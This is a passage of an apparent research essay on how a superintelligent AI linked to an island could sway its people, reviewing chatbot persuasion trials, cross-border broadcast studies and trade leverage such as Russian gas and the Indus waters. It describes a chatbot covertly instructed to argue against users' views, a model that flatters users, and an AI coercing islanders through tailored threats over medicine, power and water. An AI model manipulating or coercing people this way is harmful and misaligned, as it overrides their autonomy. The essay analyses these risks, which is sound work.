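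Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, so the 2026 study also measured donations of real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with an AI, some with one of 18 canvassers who had years of experience asking for donations, and some about a neutral subject. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, though the stakes were small.

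A chatbot that only gives advice can leave behaviour unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. There were 572 participants, including the human advisers. The average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The trial could easily have missed an effect of a few pounds, but it would have detected one proportionally as large as the AI's in the Save the Children experiment, which would have been about £20.

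People nevertheless thought far better of the AI than of the human advisers, rating it more rational, trustworthy and convincing. It wrote about eight times as many words. But it lacked an aim of its own. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised a person, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, because it adapted to what the person already wanted. It endorsed the person's plans in 87% of the conversations and never openly challenged them.

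This is some evidence that incidental influence over a data link can be small, at least for one decision on one day. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since the advice had no effect only because developers had built a model that goes along with its user. If the islanders came to trust an adviser because it was agreeable, they would still trust it if it later acquired an aim.

### How quickly the effects fade

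Most of the persuasion wears off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants who had discussed policy in the contest with human experts answered a follow-up, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Save the Children participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

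The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Still, its results fit what others have found over shorter periods. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued that social media is a good thing, and about 60% of its effect remained after three weeks.

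An AI beside an island could talk to the same people more than once. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any shift survives for a month. With one conversation a month, opinion would eventually rise to nearly 17 points above its starting level after each conversation and fall to about 7 points above it before the next. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has shown. People may tire of the argument, or everyone who can be persuaded may be persuaded the first time.

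### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiment most like living with a persuasive AI at home is by Velez and colleagues. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into two groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. The rest had the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about it.

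The covert chatbot was instructed to mention basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Eight weeks of these conversations shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

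One reason for the small effect is that the argument rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered it. The team then added an economic story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had picked this subject because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money; only 0.04% of conversations on the service touched on abortion and 0.3% on immigration.

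The argument's rarity does not fully explain the small effect, because even people who encountered it shifted their views by only about 0.07 SD. They saw much less of it than people in the open conversation did, with a median of 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the argument heard it more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

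Timing also explains part of the tenfold gap between 0.034 and 0.36. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas many people with the covert chatbot had last heard its argument days or weeks before. Among those whose chats gave it an opening to raise the topic in the final 24 hours, the effect was about 0.10 SD, although that comparison is less reliable because it depends on how people used the service. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as the effects in the contest with human experts, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD within a year. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

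Users of even this restrained chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Cruder attempts are much easier to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and newspapers soon reported it.

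### Why little persuasion shows up outside the trials

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign that chatbots had helped anyone win in the American midterm elections of November 2026, as might be expected if they can beat world champions at changing minds. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also sent text messages written by chatbots, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Covert foreign operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on them covered five that had used its models, and none had gained a real audience by the time it was published.

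Tadepalli's explanation is that trials take place in unusually easy conditions. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and they trust the chatbot by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including the price of reaching people, costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a transformative one.

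Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements are one-way messages, so their failure is weak evidence about conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Reports cover only the covert operations that were detected. The reply rate for text messages is more informative, but it does not show that conversations fail to persuade. If all of the 1.7% who replied had moved by 13 points, about what the AI achieved in the 2026 experiments, the average among the targeted voters would have moved by 0.2 points, which no poll could detect. The absence of a detectable swing is therefore what we should expect from the trials when so few people reply.

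People's firm opinions do shift somewhat when they take part in a conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris talked with likely Trump voters for about six minutes. The conversations moved them 3.9 points towards her. This is well below the shifts on policy questions, but Tadepalli notes that effects in this research were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

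Those who worry more point to the amount of time people already spend with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than skill, but they observe that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. They add that if persuasion comes to depend on these systems, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Velez and colleagues grant that even the small effect they found from covert persuasion could matter in a close election, and that a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade, which they did not do. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the longer-term danger, suggests that the worst cases might arise even after engineers make AI do what its operators want in some narrow sense, because people might still lack the philosophical competence to handle persuasive technology well. This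 is close to Christiano's worry about deliberation.

The sceptics currently have the stronger argument, because most people don't answer political messages from a machine, and a chatbot that nags its users loses customers. But both protections depend on people being able to ignore a message or switch to a different chatbot, as a voter in Florida can. Islanders who get their medical advice, schoolwork and weather warnings from one AI can't easily do either, and Hardt and colleagues expect a platform to have the most power over its users in that situation.

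The shortage of openings might also disappear. Basic income seldom comes up when people are planning a holiday, but the islanders would have good reason to ask the AI about their treaty with it, the power cable it runs and the dam it controls. The AI could be open about having a view when it answered, so its arguments would be more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

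### Stronger persuaders, longer periods and whole societies

No trial has tested a persuader far more capable than people, and extrapolation from the existing trials is unreliable. The 2025 trials suggest a gain of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing, so a millionfold increase would add nearly 10 points if the trend held. But among the models that companies had already post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

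The AI beat human experts by writing more, and that advantage may be nearly used up. A 294-word message already takes more than a minute to read, so an AI would gain little by writing even more. A superintelligence would have to do better by choosing what to say, to whom and when. The experimenters left the AI very little of that choice because they assigned topics and people at random. The small benefit from personal details reflects how well the models of 2025 used a short questionnaire. It is hardly any evidence of what a much better mind could do with ten years of someone's conversations.

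These trials were also too short to show the effects of using an AI throughout childhood. The longest exposure was eight weeks, and the longest wait before a final measurement was ten months. A pupil who asks the same AI about everything from the age of six may never form the independent opinions that researchers measure at the start of a trial and then try to change. The researchers also gave participants a subject to discuss, so the trials can't measure whether an AI changes which subjects people think about.

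Effects on individuals also do not simply add up to an effect on a society. Someone who has changed their mind may convince their family, or the family may talk them out of it within the week. In a trial, most of the people around each participant have not talked with the experimental chatbot, and their opinions probably help to pull that participant back to where they started. If every islander talked with the same AI, that pull would weaken, and no comparison group would be left on the island to show how far everyone had moved. Foreign broadcasts that reached some districts but not neighbouring ones allow a comparison closer to the scale of a whole society.

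## Natural experiments with broadcasts across borders

Radio and television signals cross borders, but hills stop some of them. If a ridge blocks a foreign station in one village but not in the next, researchers can compare communities with and without the broadcast. The exposure lasts for years, and the outcomes studied include votes, purchases and crimes as well as survey answers.

### How terrain creates a comparison group

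Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers is misleading because people choose what to watch. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, give the example of Radio Liberty, an American station that broadcast to the Soviet Union. Soviet citizens who chose to listen almost certainly had different political views from those who didn't, so a gap between the two groups would be poor evidence of the station's effect.

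Differences in terrain avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's politics. Television signals travel mostly in straight lines, so a hill between a transmitter and a village can block them. *Foreign media, migration and language*, from the European University Institute, compares people in neighbouring municipalities of communist Albania that differed only in whether terrain blocked the signal from an Italian transmitter. By the end of the regime, the share of people who spoke proficient Italian was seven percentage points higher where Italian television could be received.

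*A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) sets out the conditions that a fair comparison must meet in East Germany. People inside and outside the signal's range must be alike in other ways, and they must not have moved to get better reception. Those who could receive the broadcasts must have watched them. No other difference between the two areas, such as the number of shops, may explain the result.

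Distance is the factor most likely to distort these comparisons. Places far from a foreign transmitter are usually far from the border too, and may be poorer or more isolated for that reason. To account for this, researchers can calculate how strong the signal would be in each place if nothing blocked it, then compare places where the calculated strength is the same. The remaining differences in reception come from the terrain.

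### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Croatia and Serbia fought a war between 1991 and 1995, and some of the worst of it took place in eastern Croatia, near the Serbian border. Over a decade later, Serbia's public radio still reached some villages there. Its official mission was to strengthen Serbian national identity, and about 9% of its coverage dealt with neighbouring countries, mainly with war and war crimes. Croats can easily understand the broadcasts, since the two spoken languages differ about as much as British and American English.

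For *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues toured the region with an ordinary portable radio. In the centre of each of 139 villages, two people judged whether any Serbian public station was clear enough to listen to. At least one was clear enough in 16 villages. The team also calculated signal strength for all 417 villages within 75 km of the border.

In the villages with reception, 78% of the Croats surveyed said they listened at least occasionally. That figure is rough, since the researchers stopped only 70 people on the streets of nine villages. More than a third of respondents in villages where the portable radio had picked up nothing also said they listened, perhaps on better sets or in their cars. People seem to have listened mainly for the music, including singers from the old Yugoslavia whose songs were hard to hear in public in Croatia.

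In the 2007 parliamentary election, reception raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties by 2.6 percentage points, compared with a base of 7%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the moderate nationalists, though there is some evidence that the Social Democrats, the major party most neutral towards Serbia, also gained. The team found graffiti hostile to Serbs, such as "Kill a Serb", in 36 of the 139 villages, and reception raised the probability of finding it in a village by 35 to 40 percentage points.

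To compare the radio with other media, the researchers calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people exposed to a broadcast who change their behaviour because of it. For this they used a slightly lower estimate of the effect, 2.26 points. Only 56.2% of eligible people voted, so the change amounted to about 1.3% of the electorate. Reception raised the share of people who listened by 31.3 points, and 94.3% of people would not have voted for the extreme parties anyway, so they were still open to persuasion. The rate is therefore

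(0.0226 × 0.562) / (0.313 × 0.943) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. A similar calculation with the computed signal gives just under 3%. Both are at the low end of what other studies have found for media and their intended audiences. But the 31.3 points come from those 70 street interviews. If reception had raised listening by only 20 points, the same votes would imply a rate of nearly 7%.

Villages with good reception of Serbian radio might have been more nationalist for some other reason. As one check, the team looked at Hungarian radio, which also reaches the region but is understood by very few Croats. It had no effect on the vote, so good reception of a foreign station was not enough to produce the result; people had to understand what they heard. The villages with and without Serbian reception were also similar in nearly every other respect the team could measure, including their part in the war.

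Other checks were less clear. The pattern held in the 2011 election but barely appeared in 2003, when engineers were still repairing transmitters and many refugees voted in camps. When the researchers controlled for the signal each village would have received if nothing had blocked it, the effect of the computed signal shrank but remained, while the effect of the hand-measured reception was no longer distinguishable from chance. That is not very surprising, since only 16 villages were in range.

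A laboratory test also supports the conclusion. Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbian forces had occupied, listened to a short programme of news and songs. They all heard the same two Croatian news items, but the third item and the songs came from a Croatian station, an independent Serbian station or Serbian public radio. None of the news mentioned the war, although one of the public station's songs was about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes. Both Serbian programmes made the students more hostile to Serbs, and the public station's had the larger effect. Neither changed their attitudes to Bosnians or Hungarians.

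Serbian public radio made its programmes for Serbs in Serbia. DellaVigna and colleagues cannot rule out that somebody hoped to provoke Croats, but they think this unlikely because a broadcaster with that aim would have put its transmitters closer to Croatia. The influence on Croats was therefore almost certainly incidental, and a treaty forbidding Serbia to aim propaganda at them would not have stopped it. The islanders could be influenced in a similar way if the AI published material for people elsewhere and the islanders came across it while looking for music.

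### West German television and support for the East German regime

Some governments broadcast across a border on purpose, as the two Koreas have done with loudspeakers. According to *Television and fertility* (Bönisch and Hyll, 2022), West Germany wanted its television to give East Germans uncensored information and undermine support for communism, and it put transmitters next to the border to reach as many people as possible. Most of East Germany could watch, except an area in the north-east and the district around Dresden in the south-east, which people nicknamed the "valley of the clueless".

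Kern and Hainmueller used a survey that an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. It covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. To assure them of anonymity, the institute handed out unmarked forms to whole groups at once and collected the answers in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television. In the other seven districts, 2% said they never watched it and 65% said they watched it every day.

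People who watched and people who didn't expressed about the same support for the regime. But discontented people may have been keener to watch, which would hide the effect if the programmes made viewers more content. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared people by where they lived. They divided the difference in support between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched. This estimates the effect of watching on people who would watch if they lived within range but not if they lived in Dresden.

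After allowing for age, sex and parents' occupations, they found that viewing raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They estimated that viewing increased support by 11 to 15% on average. An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results, including when the comparison group came from Greifswald, a northern town with little reception, instead of Dresden.

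One possible explanation is that programmes about unemployment, drugs and crime made the West less appealing to East Germans. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could have been due to chance. Kern and Hainmueller favour a different explanation, escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and they argue that an evening of Western entertainment made life there more bearable. Watching West German television raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the size of the change in attachment. When the authorities asked viewers what they wanted from East German television, viewers said more entertainment and less politics.

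Applications to leave the country fit this account, and they are better evidence than a survey because people could lose their jobs for applying. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Reception doesn't fully explain such differences, since East Berlin had good reception and a rate of 11.8. A comparison within the Dresden district is more convincing. Between 1985 and 1988, its counties without reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in those with at least partial reception.

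Residents of Weissenberg, a town in the area with poor reception, had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the authorities wanted it removed. The archives show that the mayor and local party officials replied that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. These officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But in August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

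The broadcasts reached most of the population, and both governments knew that audience well and had strong reasons to get the answer right. Yet for years they were wrong about the direction of the effect, at least among the young. West Germany built transmitters to weaken the regime, and in 1961 East German youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials to protect it. The support that the broadcasts added did not save the regime, and nobody has comparable survey data for older people. Islanders deciding which of an AI's broadcasts to block could easily misjudge the direction too, while a superintelligence might predict the effects much better than they could.

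### Advertisements for goods that nobody could buy

West German television also carried advertisements, usually for less than 20 minutes a day. The advertisers were not trying to reach East Germans, who could not buy most of the goods until reunification in 1990. Bursztyn and Cantoni studied what East Germans bought after that, using data on 9,305 households in 1993 and another 11,794 in 1998. They compared households in municipalities that West German television had reached in 1989 with households in municipalities it had not.

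Households that had been able to watch bought a different mix of goods. For each extra daily minute of advertising that a type of product had received in the 1980s, they spent about 1.5% more on it in 1993 than households that had been out of range. Spending on body-care products, which had received nearly three minutes a day, was about 4.4% higher. But even after decades of Western television, these households did not spend measurably more in total, save less or borrow more.

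By 1998 the effect was about a seventh as large and indistinguishable from zero. Viewers may have lost the habits they had picked up, or the people who had been out of range may have caught up, since everyone in East Germany could see West German television from 1990 onwards. The lack of a clear difference between the two groups therefore does not show that either has returned to where it would have been without the broadcasts.

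Before 1990, a survey of household spending could not have detected the advertisements' effect, because the goods were not in the shops. The preference showed up in spending only when trade opened. On the island, the data link could likewise create demand for a product years before the first ship carried it, and checks on the islanders' behaviour in the meantime would not detect it.

### Violence, families and smoking

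Researchers have since used the East German map to study many other outcomes. *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) examines murders, attempted murders and arson attacks that newspapers reported between January 1991 and June 1993, when violence against foreigners rose sharply. West German television had reached all but 25 of the 215 counties. Counties with reception had about 1.9 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents than comparable counties without it. This is a very large difference, since the average across all counties was 1.7.

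West German television had shown almost twice as much about foreigners and foreign countries as East German television, which may have made viewers less hostile. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka could not test that explanation, because every county within range received the same programmes. They compared counties at the same driving distance from the old border, so the remaining differences in reception came mainly from the landscape.

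The size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 3.7 fewer attacks, and nearly half the counties had no attacks. When the researchers analyzed only the 51 counties where the signal was close to the limit of reception, the estimate fell to 1.2 and could have been due to chance. However, some of those counties received a poor picture, which would make a real effect look smaller.

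Bönisch and Hyll found that access to West German television lowered the birth rate. Families in East German television series had about four children, while fewer than 8% of the women on West German television had children. *The effect of West German television on smoking and health* reports that exposure made East German women 10.7 percentage points more likely to smoke but had no measurable effect on men. The paper attributes this difference to Western programmes weakening socialist society's strong taboo against women smoking.

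Together, these studies are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, because they all rely on the same two areas of poor reception. If the Dresden area was unusual in some way that nobody measured, several of them could be wrong for the same reason. Researchers who test enough outcomes on one map will also find some differences by chance. The results on spending and on support for the regime are more reliable, because the differences in spending varied with how much each product was advertised and the differences in support also appeared in the exit applications.

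### From broadcasting to conversation

A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme and cannot hear their responses. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Russian television that reached parts of Ukraine from across the border before the 2014 elections. The same broadcasts moved voters who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates further in that direction, while opponents of Russia either did not move or moved away. Pro-Russian politicians gained overall, but only because the region already leaned pro-Russian.

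An AI in conversation can learn which kind of listener it has and drop an argument that offends them. Over years of talking to the same people, it might avoid much of the backlash that limited Russian television's influence.

The effect sizes are hard to compare with those in the chatbot trials. Serbian radio changed the votes of only about 4% of the people it reached, but those were secret ballots, and the listeners had mostly tuned in for music. The chatbots' larger effects were mostly on survey answers that people gave right after an argument. The broadcasts are better evidence about the effects of years of exposure to a source, and the trials about what a source can do when it argues back.

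Broadcasts are also public, so DellaVigna and colleagues could record Serbian radio and play it to students, and the East German authorities could watch the same programmes as their citizens. If an AI holds a million private conversations, nobody can sample them without access to the records, and one islander's conversations may be a poor guide to another's.

All these studies needed people whom the broadcasts could not reach. East Germany had no such people left after the main West German channel took over the East German frequencies in 1990. Hills do not block an optical cable, so the island would have such people only if the agreement set aside a group to live without the data link.

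## Trade and resources controlled from outside

Trade and resource flows can influence the islanders even if they ignore the AI's messages, because people act differently when they have something to lose, such as their supply of medicine or river water.

### The power to interrupt trade

Trade can give one country power over another, even though it is voluntary and both sides usually gain from it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), to explain how Germany had used trade to gain a hold over its neighbours before the Second World War. He reasoned that any government can stop the trade crossing its own border, and that a partner with a lot to lose will make concessions to prevent that.

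Trade can benefit both sides very unequally. In 1938 Germany supplied 52% of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59% of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. A break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Hirschman added that producers who depend on sales to the stronger country lobby for good relations with it, so the stronger country may never need to threaten anyone. On the island, factory owners who rely on the AI's cheap electricity would have the same reason to speak up for it in the council.

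Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. In its modern form, it adds up the squares of each partner's share of the country's trade. A country with ten equal partners scores 0.1, and an island that trades only with one superintelligence would score 1.

### What a threat can extract

Economists largely neglected the rest of Hirschman's argument until recently. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) formalizes it. In the model, a dominant country demands something that a smaller country would rather not do, such as changing a vote at the United Nations, and threatens a penalty for refusal. The smaller country complies if doing so leaves it better off than refusing and then adapting as best it can. The dominant country's power is therefore limited by how much the smaller country would lose by refusing.

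Suppose an AI could cut off an island's trade, which would cost the islanders 20% of their income, and it demands a fishing treaty that would cost them 3%. They sign, though the AI could have demanded more than six times as much. An observer would see only a signed treaty and ships arriving on time. In 1956, the United States similarly threatened to withhold financial support from Britain while investors were selling the pound, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal.

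*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) points out that economic power is hard to measure because the most effective threats make their targets give in, and so never appear in trade statistics. To find some of these threats, the paper used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for discussion of penalties that governments had threatened but not yet imposed.

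Threats are also stronger when combined. China's Belt and Road Initiative offers poorer countries loans, construction projects and manufactured goods as a package, so a government that defaults on the loan risks losing all of them. The AI could likewise threaten the island's medicines, electricity and river together to influence one vote.

A stronger party that makes the same demand of everyone can gain only so much by demanding more. Mayer (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger*, a published discussion of their paper, models a dominant country that asks many others to align with it and threatens them all with the same penalty. As the demand grows, the countries that comply align more closely, but others start to refuse, and beyond some point average alignment falls. The dominant country can avoid this by tailoring its demand to each target.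 An AI that knew every household's finances could likewise tailor its demand to each household.

### The trade formula

A standard formula gives a rough size for the loss. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a wide class of economic models, a country that loses all its foreign trade loses this fraction of its real income:

1 − s^(1/k),

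where s is the share of spending that goes to home goods and k measures how easily goods can replace one another. When the cost of importing rises by 1%, imports fall by about k% relative to home goods.

The formula works because people's purchases show how much they value imports. If buyers switch easily between imports and home goods, imports that are only slightly better or cheaper can take 20% of their spending, so losing them does little harm. The same 20% may be worth a great deal to buyers who switch reluctantly. For the United States in 2000, s was 0.93 and estimates of k ran from 5 to 10, so Arkolakis and colleagues put the loss from ending all trade at 0.7% to 1.4% of income.

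The table applies the formula to an island that spends 80% or 50% of its money on home goods.

| Ease of replacement (k) | Loss if s = 0.8 | Loss if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 97% |

The same volume of trade can therefore be merely convenient or essential to survival. Clayton and colleagues derive a closely related formula for a partial cut-off, which uses the share of spending that the dominant country controls. In their model, the formula stops working when inputs complement one another, as flour and yeast do in bread. In that case k falls to zero or below, and a producer who loses one input completely can't operate. Insulin is such an input for a diabetic. Arkolakis and colleagues note that their simple formula also fails once an economy has several sectors or trades in parts and materials, but they derive more complicated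 versions for those cases.

The formula also compares one settled economy with another, so it leaves out the first winter after trade is cut off, before people have found replacements.

The model does show why a small alternative supplier can be valuable. If it is applied to medicines alone, with k = 1, and the AI stops supplying them, their effective price rises a hundredfold if the AI made 99% of them, but only tenfold if it made 90%. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that a country that controls 95% of a supply can dictate terms, but at 85% its hold weakens quickly. They think this helps explain why Western financial sanctions in 2022 had a muted effect on Russia, which had been building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones since 2014. For the islanders, a factory that makes a tenth of their medicines could remove much of the AI's leverage. But the model assumes that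 the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price, so the factory would need spare capacity.

### Russian gas and German forecasts

Germany provided an unusually public test of such calculations. In 2021 it got about 55% of its imported gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that immediately stopping Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Industrial leaders expected far worse, and a study for a trade-union research institute put the possible loss at up to 12%. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models for such a decision.

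The forecasts differed so widely mainly because nobody knew how well firms could manage with less gas. Suppose gas makes up 1% of an economy's spending and its supply falls by 30%. The loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input with others. If it is zero, every factory needs a fixed amount of gas per unit of output, and output falls by 30%. At 0.05 the loss is 11%, at 0.1 it is 2.3%, and at 0.2 it is 0.8%. Gas is very hard to replace at all these values, yet the loss ranges from 0.8% to 30%.

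Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped it around the start of September. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany had a mild recession that winter, roughly as the more optimistic forecasts had predicted. Germany bought gas from other countries, and its households and firms used about a fifth less. Some chemical companies stopped making the intermediate products that need the most gas and imported them instead.

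But Germany had advantages. The cut came in stages, after Germany had spent a summer filling its storage, and the winter was mild. The government set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and firms from high prices. Germany could also outbid poorer countries for shipments of liquefied gas, and some of those countries had blackouts as a result. An island with one cable and one supplier can't buy a replacement on a world market. The German case is good evidence that people adapt to losing a large supplier when others exist, but we can't infer much from it about losing the only one.

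### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, especially in the strong magnets inside electric motors. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them.

The United States spent about $170 million on imported rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of its GDP. Under the trade formula with k = 1, a complete stop in this trade would cause a loss of the same fraction of GDP. But in May, Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for about a week because it could not get enough magnets. Motor manufacturers had few substitutes at short notice, and a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a car from being finished.

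China announced much broader controls in October 2025, including licences for some foreign-made products containing only traces of Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements. The United States lowered some tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries. The talks also covered other subjects, so the concessions can't all be credited to rare earths. Still, the timing fits Hirschman's argument, since China gained bargaining power from being able to stop the trade, even though it didn't stop it for long.

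Each use of this power also gives customers a reason to develop alternatives. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded similarly to American controls on computer chips, by spending more on their own research. But a new mine or refinery takes years to open, and the supplier can make many demands in the meantime. A superintelligence might also choose the timing and size of its demands so that building an alternative never seemed worth the cost.

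### The Indus waters

India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960. India got the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan got most of the water of the three western ones, although they flow through Indian-controlled territory first. Pakistan irrigates most of its farmland from the basin. The treaty survived several wars. In April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and declared the treaty "in abeyance". Pakistan denied involvement and said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

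India could suspend the treaty in a day, but it couldn't stop the rivers because its reservoirs on the western rivers hold only a small fraction of a year's flow, and diverting more would take large new dams and canals. What it could do immediately was change when water reached Pakistan and withhold information about the rivers. In early May it flushed sediment out of two reservoirs on the Chenab and refilled them, and Pakistani officials reported that the river's flow at the border dropped by about 90% within a day. Such a drop matters most when farmers are sowing. India also stopped sharing river data through the treaty's commission. During the floods of August 2025, it passed warnings to Pakistan through diplomats instead, describing them as humanitarian.

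Flushing a reservoir is ordinary maintenance, so farmers downstream, like the islanders, would have trouble telling a hostile release from a routine one. North Korean dam releases on the Imjin River have raised the same doubt in South Korea.

A court of arbitration set up under the treaty ruled in June 2025 that it kept its authority despite India's suspension. In August it ruled that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's use. India rejects the court's authority, and its home minister said in June that the treaty would never be restored. India has also sped up hydroelectric projects that will give it more control over the timing of the flow. It has thus rejected the legal limit on its power while a physical limit remains, and that limit will take time to remove. People downstream would have no such delay if an AI already controlled the river's gates or could build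 a dam in weeks.

### Harm from trade that nobody interrupts

Trade can also change a society when it runs smoothly and nobody makes a threat. After 1990, and especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Chinese factories sold far more furniture, clothes and toys to the United States. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied the effects on American towns that made the same goods.

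"The China Syndrome" divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and measured each one's exposure to Chinese imports by the industries it had previously specialised in. Imports might also rise because Americans wanted more of a product, which would hide any damage to local producers. To separate out the effect of Chinese competition, the study used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries in the same industries. More exposed places lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, and their residents claimed more disability benefits. The study attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

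In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the same three economists and Kaveh Majlesi found that places exposed to Chinese competition shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In related work they calculated that if Chinese competition had grown half as much, the Democrats would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and so the presidency. If that is even roughly right, Chinese exporters helped decide the election without intending to. But the calculation assumes that everything else about the election would have stayed the same, so it is much less certain than the job losses.

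These studies compare places with one another and don't measure the effect on the whole country. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) modelled the whole economy and found that trade with China made Americans about 0.2% better off on average while eliminating around 550,000 manufacturing jobs. The average could rise despite these losses because cheap goods helped everybody a little, while factory closures badly hurt only some towns.

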